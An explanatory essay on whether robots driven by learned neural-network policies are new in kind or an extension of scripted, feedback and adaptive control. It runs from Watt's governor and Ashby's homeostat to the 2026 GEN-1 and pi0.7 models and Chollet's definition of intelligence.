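# Adaptive machines and scripted automation: a difference in kind or in degree?

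## Scripts, feedback, adaptation and learning

Automation is the use of machines to run a process with little or no human intervention. For most of its history, engineers specified the machine's responses, either as a fixed sequence of movements or as rules that tied each sensor reading to an action. Many newer machines, especially robots, get their responses from a neural network, whose parameters a computer has adjusted using recorded examples or trial and error. Engineers and commentators disagree about whether this makes them a new kind of machine or a further development of an old one.

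The claim of novelty comes mostly from developers. When the robotics company Generalist announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026, it wrote that robots need the ability "to respond and adapt rather than rely on predefined behaviors", and called this improvisation. In the same month, the start-up Physical Intelligence claimed a "step-change in generalization" for *π0.7* (2026), a model that performs tasks absent from its training data. The Decoder, in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, pointed to training recordings that come close to one of the showcase tasks, and asked whether the model had solved something new or recalled something similar. The developers concede that their dataset is so large and varied that they can hardly establish which tasks are new. The French trade publication Clubic, in *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter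 des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises*, added that each team sets its own test conditions and success criteria, so outsiders have no common method for checking the results. Others may accept the performance but deny that it is novel, because engineers have worked on self-adjusting controllers since the 1950s, as Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*.

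### Automation, robotics, autonomy

The everyday words "automation" and "robotics" are of limited help here. In a conversation among members of a professional society, published as Robohub's *Robotics and automation?* (2026), Mariateresa Pedone tied automation to repeatable, predictable processes, and robotics to the cases where automation needs a physical presence. Claudio Pacchierotti did not think either one fits neatly inside the other, because software can automate a process without a robot, and a person can steer a robot remotely with hardly any automation. He tests the definition of a robot on schoolchildren with the example of a washing machine, which most people would not call a robot even though it acts on the physical world and runs by itself.

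The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), is stricter. It defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them, and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A later draft, ISO (2025), keeps both definitions and lists a remotely operated manipulator among devices that are not quite robots, contrary to Pacchierotti's usage. The definition of autonomy requires sensing but not learning. A machine whose every response an engineer wrote can therefore be autonomous in the ISO sense, so the term does not distinguish written responses from learned ones.

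### One block, six machines

Suppose a robot arm has to put a block into a bowl on the same table. Just before it starts, someone slides the block ten centimetres to the side.

The simplest design replays a fixed movement. An engineer enters a list of positions, or pushes the arm through them by hand while the controller records, and the arm then follows the list: go to the block's place, close the gripper, lift, go to the bowl, open. ISO calls such a list a task program and counts hand-guiding as a form of programming. The arm may well measure its own joint angles, but no sensor measures the block. With respect to the block, this is open-loop control, meaning that the arm acts without a sensor checking the result. Only the arm's place in the list changes during the run. If the block has been moved, the gripper still closes, travels to the bowl and opens, but it carries nothing.

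A list of this kind is a script, a sequence of actions that a person wrote in advance, and a script can have branches. Suppose the engineer fits one light sensor at the usual place and another at a second place, then adds an instruction to try the second place if the first is empty, and to stop and sound an alarm if both are empty. The machine now responds to a displaced block, but only in the ways on the list. Each sensor gives a single yes-or-no reading at the moment of the check. If the block is at the second place, the arm moves it to the bowl. If the block is three centimetres short of that place, the alarm sounds. If someone moves the block after the check, the arm closes on air as before. More branches would let the machine handle more situations, but somebody has to decide what the arm should do in each one, and ten yes-or-no conditions already distinguish 1,024 situations.

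A feedback controller needs no list of places. A camera measures the block's position r many times a second, sensors in the arm give the gripper's position y, and the controller sets the gripper's speed in proportion to the gap:

u = K · (r − y)

The engineer picks the gain K. With K at 2 per second, a gap of ten centimetres shrinks to about 1.4 centimetres after one second and about 0.2 after two. The same formula covers every position within reach, including ones the engineer never considered, so the program needs no separate instruction for a block ten centimetres to the side. If someone moves the block again halfway through, the next measurement corrects the course. K and the formula stay fixed throughout, even as the arm's movements change. The controller fails where closing the measured gap is not enough. A box in between will stop the gripper, a block standing on its edge may need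 another grip, and if the camera system reports a shadow's position as the block's, the arm will go to the shadow.

Now let the arm itself change: a worn motor turns each command into half the intended speed. The feedback controller still arrives, in twice the time. An adaptive controller deals with the wear as well. The early definition that Annaswamy and Fradkov report, from Drenick and Shahbender in 1957, is of a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. The best-known early recipe, the MIT rule of 1958, puts a second loop around the feedback loop. The engineer specifies a reference, the course that the gripper's position ought to follow over time. The outer loop measures the error e, the actual position minus the reference position, and changes the gain, now written θ because it varies, at the rate

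dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here k sets the speed of adaptation, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error would change if the gain were slightly higher. With the worn motor, the gripper lags behind its reference on the way to the block, so e is negative. A higher gain would move the gripper forward, so ∂e/∂θ is positive. Their product is negative, so the minus sign in the rule makes θ rise, over one reach or several, towards twice its old value. At that value the worn arm moves as the new one did. Self-tuning regulators achieve the same result by a different method. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) describes them as estimating a model of the machine while it runs and repeatedly computing the best controller for the latest estimate.

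Here the controller does change in use, but only within a form that the engineer laid down. It can find a better gain but cannot discover that a box can go to one side. The MIT rule can also make a machine unstable, especially when the adjustment of the parameters lags well behind the measurement of the error. Later rules came with proofs of stability, but even these proved fragile against outside disturbances and features of the machine that the model left out, and researchers worked on this problem through the 1980s. Another difficulty is that a gripper at rest over a motionless block produces no error, so θ stays the same even if it is wrong. Feldbaum's idea of dual control, from 1960, addresses this difficulty. A good controller has to probe the machine to learn about it and be cautious to keep it steady, and too much of either interferes with the other.

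In the fifth design, engineers choose a neural network and a training procedure instead of writing the formula themselves. One such procedure adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, until its outputs match the movements of people who put blocks into bowls. Another is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. *Online Policies for Real-Time Control Using MRAC-RL* (2021) describes the reinforcement learning loop: run the current policy, record what happens, use the records to shift the weights towards a higher score, and run the new policy to collect new records. Both procedures are optimisation, which means adjusting parameters to raise a score or lower an error. After training, the engineers freeze the weights and deploy the network.

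Such a network takes in camera images and often a written instruction. One that turns both into robot movements is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. If the training data contained blocks in many places, the arm goes to the displaced block. It may also reach around the box or try again after a slip, if the training data included something similar enough. Only the images and the actions change as the network runs, so with a worn motor the thousandth attempt goes no better than the first unless the input includes some record of earlier attempts. The engineers chose the data, the score and the network, and the optimisation produced the rule from these.

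Learned policies are weakest at the edge of the training distribution, the range of situations that the data represents. Training in simulation, for instance, requires assumed values for the machine's properties, and if the real arm differs, the policy is fitted to the wrong values. Other faults are harder to foresee. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes networks fine-tuned (trained further) only to place one block in one bowl, which sometimes went on to sort blocks by colour. A user who wanted only the original task may count that as a fault. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put five general-purpose Claude models in charge of a simulated robot, in scenarios designed to bring out failures. The models often misjudged their surroundings, though they behaved almost faultlessly when the same situations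 were presented as text. Delays can also cause failures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, can specify gripper positions directly, but according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* it pauses for seconds before each movement. Unless a faster system monitors the table, the loop is open between observations, and if someone moves a block in that interval, the robot fails much as it would with a fixed movement.

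The sixth design leaves the weights frozen and puts a demonstration into the input, a form of in-context learning. GEN-1.5, from August 2026, is a robot foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for use on many tasks) with thirty seconds of memory. A person performs a new task once with a pair of handheld grippers and places the recording, three to twelve seconds long, in that memory. The rest of the memory holds the robot's most recent sensor data. In the block example, the recording shows the block in its old place. If the robot replayed the recorded movement, it would close on air again, so the network's output has to preserve the goal of the demonstration but fit the motion to the current images. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues that a demonstration specifies a task far more precisely than language does, down to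 where exactly an object should end up. But a single recording can fit "into the bowl" and "thirty centimetres to the right" equally well, and only earlier training can favour the first.

Generalist reports an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks with one demonstration and no change to the model's weights. Ten small weight updates, using five minutes of examples per task, raised the rate to 83%, but that is fine-tuning, which belongs to the fifth design. These are the company's own figures, and it describes the skills from a single demonstration as more brittle than fine-tuned ones. A skill from a demonstration also lasts only as long as the recording stays in the input, because the weights don't change.

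### Policies, and two questions about them

One definition covers all six. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that takes the record of a system up to now and returns the next action. Write o for an observation and a for an action. The history at step t is

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and a policy π is a rule of the form

aₜ = π(hₜ)

A policy chooses each action using only past information. Recht looks for policies rather than sequences of actions because disturbances make the next state uncertain, and a controller that observes before it acts can keep correcting for them. A fixed sequence is the limiting case, a policy that depends only on the length of the history.

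| Design | How it computes the action | Response to a moved block | What changes in use, besides the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed movement | aₜ = s(t) | None | Nothing |
| Script with a sensor branch | aₜ = s₁(t) or s₂(t), by one check | At the check, in listed cases | Nothing |
| Feedback controller | aₜ = K · (rₜ − yₜ) | Continuous | Nothing |
| Adaptive controller | aₜ = θₜ · (rₜ − yₜ) | Continuous | The gain θ |
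| Learned policy, frozen weights | aₜ = f(recent history; w) | Continuous, within what training covers | The recent history in the input |
| Learning from a demonstration | aₜ = f(D, recent history; w) | Continuous, less reliable | The demonstration D and the recent history |

Responding to the environment is different from changing the rule, though writers on robots often treat the first as if it were the second. A feedback controller responds continuously under a rule that never changes. Conversely, an arm could replay a stored movement without looking, then shift that movement between runs by the distance it missed. Its rule would change after every run, but it would respond to nothing during a run. If someone displaced the block by the same ten centimetres each time, the arm would learn to hit it, but a single new displacement would make it miss again.

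Whether a rule changes also depends on what one counts as the rule. The adaptive controller has a changing gain θₜ, but θₜ is determined by its starting value and all sensor readings since. One can therefore substitute it out and write the whole controller as aₜ = π(hₜ), with a fixed π. Turing (1950) asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe how it will react whatever its history. He answered that the full rules are time-invariant, and that learning changes rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold only for a while. He offered the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

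The same holds for a network with a demonstration in its input. The weights w and π as a whole stay fixed, but the mapping from the present image to the next movement changes with the demonstration. So we can't tell whether a system learns in use from the fact that its weights are frozen, nor can we conclude that it does something remarkable because a parameter changes. It is more useful to compare how many lower-level rules the fixed upper level can produce. The adaptive controller in the example has one rule for each value of θ, so its rules lie along a line. A network with thirty seconds of video and movement in its input can produce an enormously larger set, and only tests can show how much of it is useful.

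### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

People who call learned behaviour qualitatively new may mean that no fixed program could produce it. No digital machine strictly meets this test. Turing's point applies to all six designs and also to training, since the training procedure is itself a fixed program. If "fixed program" is used more loosely to mean a list of movements, with or without branches, then learned policies meet the test, but so do the one-line feedback controller and a thermostat with a proportional valve. Neither definition separates the machines of 2026 from those of 1950.

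A second, stronger meaning is that nobody could have written the behaviour by hand. According to The Decoder, π0.7 combines a language model of four billion parameters with a part of 860 million parameters that generates the movements. No engineer would set those parameters one at a time. Turing made a similar estimate for a machine that could hold a conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might finish in fifty years, and he proposed to teach the machine instead because "some more expeditious method seems desirable". His obstacle was the amount of labour, which is a matter of degree. It is also hard to prove that nobody could have written something. The feedback controller replaces an endless list of branches with one line, and an engineer who knew only branches might have thought its behaviour impossible to write. A claim in this sense needs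 evidence that people have tried to write the behaviour and failed, or a reason why no short program would produce it.

The third meaning is an abrupt jump in performance. This is the easiest to test, and "step-change" seems to be a claim of this sort. However, whether progress looks like a jump depends on the measure. Suppose that a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that each succeeds independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the success rate for the whole task rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. Counting finished tasks therefore shows a leap even though the individual steps improved steadily. Generalist reports a similar contrast for GEN-1.5. The model's error in predicting the next action kept falling over more than eight months of training, but its ability to work from one demonstration surprised the team when they tried it.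 A jump also does not require learning. If the block never lies in the same place twice, replacing the fixed movement with the feedback controller, a single line that an engineer wrote, takes the arm from almost no successes to almost no failures.

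## The case that learned behaviour is a new kind of capability

Industrial robots have been fast and reliable since the early 1960s, and those who consider learned behaviour new do not dispute this. In the April 2026 post that introduced GEN-1, Generalist says engineers achieved it by building precise machines and tightly controlling everything around them. The company describes its own approach as "intelligence instead of restriction". It defines mastery of a task as a combination of reliability, speed and "improvisational intelligence", and believes that robotics has most critically lacked the last of these. It takes its idea of intelligence from the psychologist William James, who saw it as the ability to reach the same goal by different means.

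### Controlled surroundings

The economist Autor (2014) gave much the same account of automation twelve years earlier, in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. He used the term environmental control for simplifying the place where a machine works because nobody can make the machine flexible enough. Robots install windshields on assembly lines, but repair companies send technicians to replace broken ones, since removing the old glass and preparing the frame took more adaptability than robots had at the time. In warehouses that used Kiva Systems' equipment, robots carried whole shelves across a level floor and people handled all the goods. Google's self-driving car, which Autor compared to "a train running on invisible tracks", checked its sensor readings against a map that engineers had prepared by hand. It braked for pedestrians by itself, but it signalled its human operator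 to take over when the road differed from the map, for instance because of a detour.

On this account, a scripted robot is reliable partly because of its surroundings, and it fails without the fixtures that put every part in the same place. If another robot succeeds where nobody has arranged anything for it, the success must come from the robot itself, and supporters of the view count this as a new capability. The contrast is sharp for a robot that repeats a fixed movement, but less so for one with feedback control, which already doesn't need every part to be in a fixed place. Engineers can therefore relax the restrictions on a robot's surroundings one at a time, and they began to do so long before they trained neural networks.

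### The GEN-1 results

Generalist pretrains GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of recordings that people made with wearable devices while doing physical activities. None of this data comes from robots. Engineers then add about one hour of robot data per task, from which the network has to learn the task and the robot's body at the same time. Generalist compares GEN-1's success rates on three tasks with those of its predecessor, GEN-0, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

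| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0. All of these results are Generalist's own, and The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes them to the company. Generalist concedes that some tasks did not reach a 99% success rate, and that some would need an even higher rate to be useful.

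The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, because the two versions of GEN-0 differ in little else. The rise from 64% to 99% has no single cause, because between the two models Generalist added data and computing power, reinforcement learning, a form of human guidance and new methods for running the network. Generalist calls the result "a step change in capabilities", a claim that performance jumped abruptly. Failures did fall from 36 in 100 attempts to one. But the comparison makes progress look more abrupt than it was, because it uses GEN-0 as it stood in November 2025 and leaves out intermediate versions. Generalist mentions that it had since shown an improved GEN-0 on a task similar to phone packing.

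Evidence for improvisation comes from a task in which the robot puts together kits of car parts. When a bump leaves a washer badly placed in its gripper, the robot may set the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slit to shift its grip, or bring in its other hand. Generalist says these behaviours are "well outside the training distribution". Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports the company's further claim that the model can connect "ideas from different places in order to solve new problems".

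Generalist gives no measured rate for any of this. It does not say how often a washer slips, how often each response follows, or how often the response works. Nor can we work it out from the success rates. If m is the share of attempts in which something goes wrong, and r is the share of those mishaps from which the robot recovers, the success rate is

S = (1 − m) + m · r

A robot that has a mishap in 1% of attempts and never recovers has the same 99% success rate as one that has a mishap in 20% of attempts and recovers from 95% of those mishaps. Only the second could be improvising. In August 2026 Generalist wrote that improvisation was more frequent and more sophisticated in GEN-1.5 than in GEN-1, but again gave no rate. For now the washer is an anecdote about what the robot can do, and the case for a new kind of capability must rest largely on more general arguments.

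### Skills that nobody can write down

One such argument starts from the premise that programmers cannot write a program for a task if nobody can state its rules. Autor wrote in 2014 that computers "do not improvise solutions for unexpected cases"; they follow procedures that programmers lay out, so a programmer must understand every step of a task before writing the program. Yet people can break an egg on the edge of a bowl, or recognise a species of bird from a glimpse, without being able to state the rules they follow. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

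Autor gives the example of an engineer who programs a machine to recognise chairs. If she defines a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, the program will miss the many chairs that lack one of these. If she makes the back optional, it will accept tables. A child can tell chairs from other objects in nearly every case but cannot state the rule she needs. With machine learning, she doesn't have to define a chair. She supplies labelled examples of chairs and other objects, and the training procedure estimates which features make "chair" the more likely label. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes the computer scientist Friedberg, who described the choice in 1958: people either reduce an activity to an exact science or "develop a machine that can do things without being told precisely how".

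A decade after his first paper, Autor (2024) judged in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that machines had crossed this barrier. He wrote that AI could now "depart from script, to improvise based on training and experience", and that it acquired capabilities nobody had explicitly engineered. He compared a traditional program to a classical performer who plays only the notes on the page, and AI to a jazz musician.

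This argument gives some support to the claim that nobody could have written the behaviour by hand. It has no bearing on whether performance jumped or whether a fixed program could produce the behaviour. Its support is limited because people's inability to state their own rule is an obstacle only to copying that rule, and an engineer may find a different one. Autor wrote in 2024 that before AI a programmer would have had to specify "all relevant steps, branches and exceptions" for a robot to ride a bicycle. But a feedback controller can measure how far the bicycle leans and steer towards that side, and an engineer can derive its formula from mechanics without knowing how cyclists do it. Chairs are a harder case because there is no comparable theory of what makes something a chair.

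Autor's earlier wording allows for this. He put the limit at processes that neither the engineers nor "the scientific community at large" explicitly understand, and that limit moves as science advances. So the paradox explains, task by task, why nobody has yet programmed certain behaviours, but it does not prove that a short program for them is impossible.

Even if a machine can infer a rule from examples, the rule may not hold in unusual cases, which are the ones that call for improvisation. In 2014 Autor found researchers divided. Some expected that more computing power and larger databases would bring machine learning up to human ability. Others suspected that it would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. Autor noted that a chair is made for sitting on, and that a network trained only on pictures may not learn this purpose. A traffic cone looks somewhat like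 a chair, but anyone who considers human anatomy can tell that it isn't meant for sitting on. By 2024 he was more confident in machine learning, but his everyday examples were an email program that completes a sentence, a watch that asks whether its wearer has fallen, and a car that steers itself back into its lane. In these examples, machines make judgements that are hard to write as rules, but in situations that their designers had foreseen.

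### Cases that nobody can list

Even when people can describe a skill perfectly well, a script can respond only to the cases on its list, and unusual cases are numerous even if each one is rare. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred goes wrong in some odd way, that there are 10,000 equally likely ways, and that the robot has no response to any of them. A team that writes recovery routines for a hundred of these lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.99%. A learned policy that recovers in half of all odd cases lowers it to 0.5%. In practice some mishaps are much more common than others, so the first hundred routines would help more than this, but they would still leave more cases than any team could work through. Generalist has this in mind when it speaks of "long-tail events" and of a generality that is "impossible to match with traditional automation".

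An engineering student at the University of Toronto reports something similar from outside the industry in *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*. The student and a research lead spent six weeks training a vision-language-action model for the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a Stanford competition in household tasks. After training on 22 tasks, the robot began to back up, turn and try again when it failed to grasp an object, and to change its angle of approach when it hit a door frame. According to the student, no training demonstration contained these behaviours and nobody had predicted them. The team discovered them while watching evaluation runs. On many tasks, the model trained on all the tasks also predicted the demonstrated actions better than models trained on a single task, so the variety of the data seems to have helped.

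The report includes no count of the recoveries, and the team's final score in the competition was 1.78%, so even if the robot recovered often, it rarely completed a whole task. Some of the retries can also be explained without any memory of failure. After a missed grasp, the camera shows an object in front of an empty gripper, much as it does at the start of an ordinary approach, so a policy that has learned to approach from such a view will approach again. The student's other observations fit this explanation. The model had no memory of its earlier actions, and the robot would carry a box to the garage and leave again without putting it down. On navigation tasks, it succeeded about 30% of the time when it planned afresh at every step, and 100% when it carried out fifty actions, for about two seconds, before looking again. Backing away from the object is harder to explain, unless the demonstrations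 contained similar movements in other situations. The student does not describe how the team ruled that out.

Supporters can reply that the plain explanation is compatible with their claim. If one general rule produces a sensible retry in thousands of situations that nobody listed, the robot has the coverage they claim for it, however it works inside. That is a fair reply, but the one-line feedback controller also covers infinitely many situations. The learned policy may add coverage of cases that differ in kind. A formula can shrink the gap between gripper and block because that gap is a quantity, but a slipped washer requires a different sequence of contacts.

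An engineer could usually have written any single recovery by hand. "If the grip is bad, put the part down and start again" takes a few lines, provided that the robot can detect a bad grip. Once she has seen the trick with the slit, she could try to write that as well. It is harder to think of all such tricks in advance and to write enough of them. This is Turing's obstacle of labour again, though in practice a large enough difference in labour decides what gets built. To show that the difference goes beyond labour, someone would have to let a team of engineers attempt the same tasks with written routines and compare the results on mishaps that neither side had prepared for. Generalist offers no such comparison to support its claim of "impossible to match".

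### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's paper gives this view precise terms. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and defined intelligence as the efficiency of acquisition. He made the distinction because developers can give a program skill without making it intelligent. If an engineer solves an intelligence-test problem and writes the solution into a program, the program can pass the test with no intelligence of its own. Similarly, a human chess champion has shown a general ability by learning the game, but a chess program need not have that ability.

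Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game does not generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it. Local generalisation means coping with new examples of a familiar kind, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole class of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought arguably no AI system had reached the broad level.

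In these terms, handling a displaced block within the range of the training data requires local generalisation. Regrasping a washer in ways that were absent from the data and that the developers did not anticipate would be a step towards broad generalisation. GEN-1's use of an hour of robot data per task is also relevant to efficiency, and Generalist says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. A script learns nothing, so an engineer has to program every new task. GEN-1.5, which can attempt a task after a single demonstration, would extend this trend.

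Chollet's argument also counts against treating learned behaviour as a new kind of capability. He wrote that being programmed through data is "no guarantee of generalization or intelligence", since developers can produce skill with training examples just as they can with handwritten rules. He imagines a table that stores a vast number of situations, each with a suitable action, and responds to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, such a table could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet believed that the deep learning models of 2019 resembled the table. He allowed that later models might generalise better, but high skill alone would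 not prove that they did.

A fair measure of efficiency therefore has to include the half million hours of recordings that came before the hour of robot data, and it matters how closely those recordings resemble the task. If many of them show people folding boxes, the hour may mostly serve to connect a known skill to a new body. But half a million hours is about the waking time of an 85-year-old, and a person who learns to fold an unfamiliar box in a minute also draws on a lot of earlier experience handling objects. So pretraining does not disqualify the claim, but nobody can assess the claim without knowing what the recordings contain. Chollet's strictest standard, developer-aware generalisation, counts only situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before. He applies it to "either learning or static" systems, so a handwritten controller could in principle meet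 it too.

Some critics question the definition itself. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient acquisition, but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) discusses Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which consist of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. An advantage of such a definition is that a system cannot easily satisfy it by accumulating training data, but the tests may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. A high score on abstract puzzles would therefore not settle whether a robot can deal with a slipped washer.

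The larger difficulty for the question of novelty is where Chollet draws his line. He separates the process of acquiring skills from the skills it produces, and a policy with frozen weights is a product of that process. By the time GEN-1 folds boxes, the training procedure and the engineers who ran it have already produced the skill. His distinction therefore does not put all learned policies on one side and all written controllers on the other. An adaptive controller that finds a new gain during use does acquire something, though only within a very narrow range. Chollet calls general intelligence "a spectrum" and describes the history of AI as a slow climb along it. His framework does not support the claim that a fixed program could not produce the behaviour, or that nobody could have written one that did. Researchers could use it to detect an abrupt jump if the data needed for an unfamiliar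 task fell suddenly, even after they accounted for all earlier experience.

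## The case that the difference is one of degree

Chollet describes gradual progress along a spectrum, which fits the view that learned behaviour is not new in kind. People who hold this view say that a robot that regrasps a slipped washer does more of what machines have done since the 1940s, and in a simpler form since the 1780s. They support this with historical evidence of what the early machines could do, and with the conceptual argument that the word "adaptive" doesn't correspond to any boundary in the machines themselves.

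### From the governor to the checkers program

James Watt fitted a centrifugal governor to a steam engine in 1788. The engine turns a vertical spindle, and two iron balls hang from the top of the spindle on arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. If l is the length of the arms, g the acceleration of gravity and ω the speed of rotation, the arms settle at an angle φ to the spindle such that

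cos φ = g / (l · ω²)

With arms of 30 centimetres, the balls hang at about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and at about 47 degrees at 66. When a mill's load drops and the engine starts to race, the balls rise, the valve closes and the engine slows again, whatever the size of the drop. This mechanism is the feedback controller of the block example, made of iron, with a fixed gain and a small permanent error. The error arises because a heavier load needs a wider valve opening, which requires the balls to hang lower and the engine to run a little more slowly.

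In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow put machines and animals into one classification. They considered only what an object does in relation to its surroundings, not its inner structure. They divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, and purposeful behaviour by whether the object uses signals from the goal while pursuing it. A target-seeking torpedo uses such signals, but a frog striking at a fly gets none once the strike has begun. Behaviour with feedback can also be predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

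Most of these divisions are differences in kind, so the classification does little to show that all differences are matters of degree. But none of the divisions separates machines from animals or depends on whether the object has learned its responses, so a torpedo that an engineer designed in every detail ranks above the striking frog.

The governor and the torpedo follow a fixed rule, but the homeostat, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed in March 1948, changed its own. It consisted of four bomb control units from the Royal Air Force, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the others a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre. These currents pushed the other magnets in a direction and with a force that depended on the sign and strength of the connections. Under some settings the magnets settled after a nudge, and under others they drove each other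 to the ends of their range. When a magnet strayed too far, a stepping switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations, and they kept stepping until the magnets returned to the centre and stayed there.

Ashby describes several tests of his homeostat in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He reversed a connection by hand, so that a push to the left became a push to the right, and the machine stepped through new settings until it was stable again. He also joined two magnets so that they could only move together, and the machine again found a stable setting. He had not built in a response to either change, only a rule for when to keep searching.

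The search was blind, however. If one setting in a hundred is stable, such a machine needs a hundred tries on average. If twenty connections must all have the right sign, only about one setting in a million works, and at one try per second the search takes twelve days on average. Even so, Ashby speculated in 1948 that a perfected homeostat might play chess with more subtlety than its designer. When Turing heard of the project, he wrote to Ashby that there was no need to build a special machine, because Ashby could simulate one on the Automatic Computing Engine, a general-purpose computer. If Turing was right, a fixed program could do everything the homeostat did.

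Aircraft gave engineers a practical reason to replace blind search with something faster. At a given air density, the force from a tail surface grows with the square of the speed, so when the speed doubles, the same deflection has four times the effect and the autopilot's gain should fall to a quarter. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that high-performance aircraft met such a wide range of conditions that constant gains would have confined them to a small part of it. Honeywell's MH-96 system, which flew on the third X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s, solved the problem without measuring speed or air density. It raised the gain until the control loop showed the first signs of oscillation, then held it near that point. In November 1967 the aircraft came out of a spin into a sustained oscillation that kept the system from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up, and the pilot,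 Michael Adams, died. The system had adapted well for years by relying on one signal, and it failed when its designers' assumptions about that signal no longer held.

In the same period Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play checkers, which he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as mobility or control of the centre. It learned by having one copy of itself, Alpha, play against another, Beta. At each turn Alpha compared the formula's score for the current position with the score it got by looking ahead. The second score used more information, so Alpha treated the difference as an error in the formula and adjusted the weights to reduce it. When Alpha played better than Beta, Beta received Alpha's weights. The formula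 used 16 of 38 possible features at a time, and Alpha regularly replaced the least useful one with another from the list. Only the weight on having more pieces than the opponent stayed fixed, which gave the program a fixed measure of success. According to Samuel, after eight to ten hours of play the program could beat the person who had written it.

Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the mathematics that adaptive control shares with machine learning. By 1964 the engineer Bernard Widrow had noted that a rule much like the MIT rule was also central to pattern recognition, and his adaptive filters became part of the foundation of neural networks. Feldbaum's tension between probing and caution reappears in machine learning as the tension between exploration and exploitation. By 1992 Sutton and colleagues had published a paper titled *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*.

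The history undermines several claims of novelty. By 1948 a machine had found responses its builder had not specified, and by 1959 another had exceeded its programmer's skill. The history is weaker evidence that nothing new has happened since, because the same method can produce very different results. Each early machine searched a range that a person had laid out: 25 positions per switch, one gain, 38 features. Samuel would have liked his program to generate its own features but knew of no satisfactory way to do it. Training a deep network does roughly this, since the inner layers come to compute features that nobody listed. One could reasonably call that a break from the earlier machines. Defenders of a difference in degree would answer that the search works as before over a much larger range, and that someone still chose the range by choosing the network.

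### Adaptive from whose point of view?

Engineers disagreed about what "adaptive" meant almost as soon as they began to use the word. Annaswamy and Fradkov mention many definitions from the late 1950s, which differed over what was adapting, in response to what, on what time scale and from whose viewpoint. On a loose definition, a system is adaptive if it can modify its activity to reach a preferred state. Ordinary error-correcting devices meet this definition, as the chapter *Adaptive Systems in Biology* notes, and so does Watt's governor.

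In *On the definition of adaptivity*, the systems theorist Zadeh (1963) defined adaptivity relative to a family of conditions and a standard of acceptable performance. A system is adaptive if it meets the standard under every condition in the family. The definition does not require any change inside the system. A heavy flywheel is adaptive with respect to brief changes in load if the standard allows its speed to vary by five per cent, but may not be if the standard allows only one per cent. On this definition, it makes little sense to ask whether a machine is adaptive without specifying the conditions and the standard.

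Brian Gaines developed the idea in an encyclopaedia article of about 1969, *Adaptive Control Theory*. He held that adaptivity is a relationship between a controller, the system it controls and the controller's purpose. Since the designer or an observer assigns the purpose, what counts as adaptive depends on their point of view, and "every controller is in some sense 'adaptive'". But Gaines added that once people agree on a point of view, well-defined procedures can determine how far and in what way a controller is adaptive.

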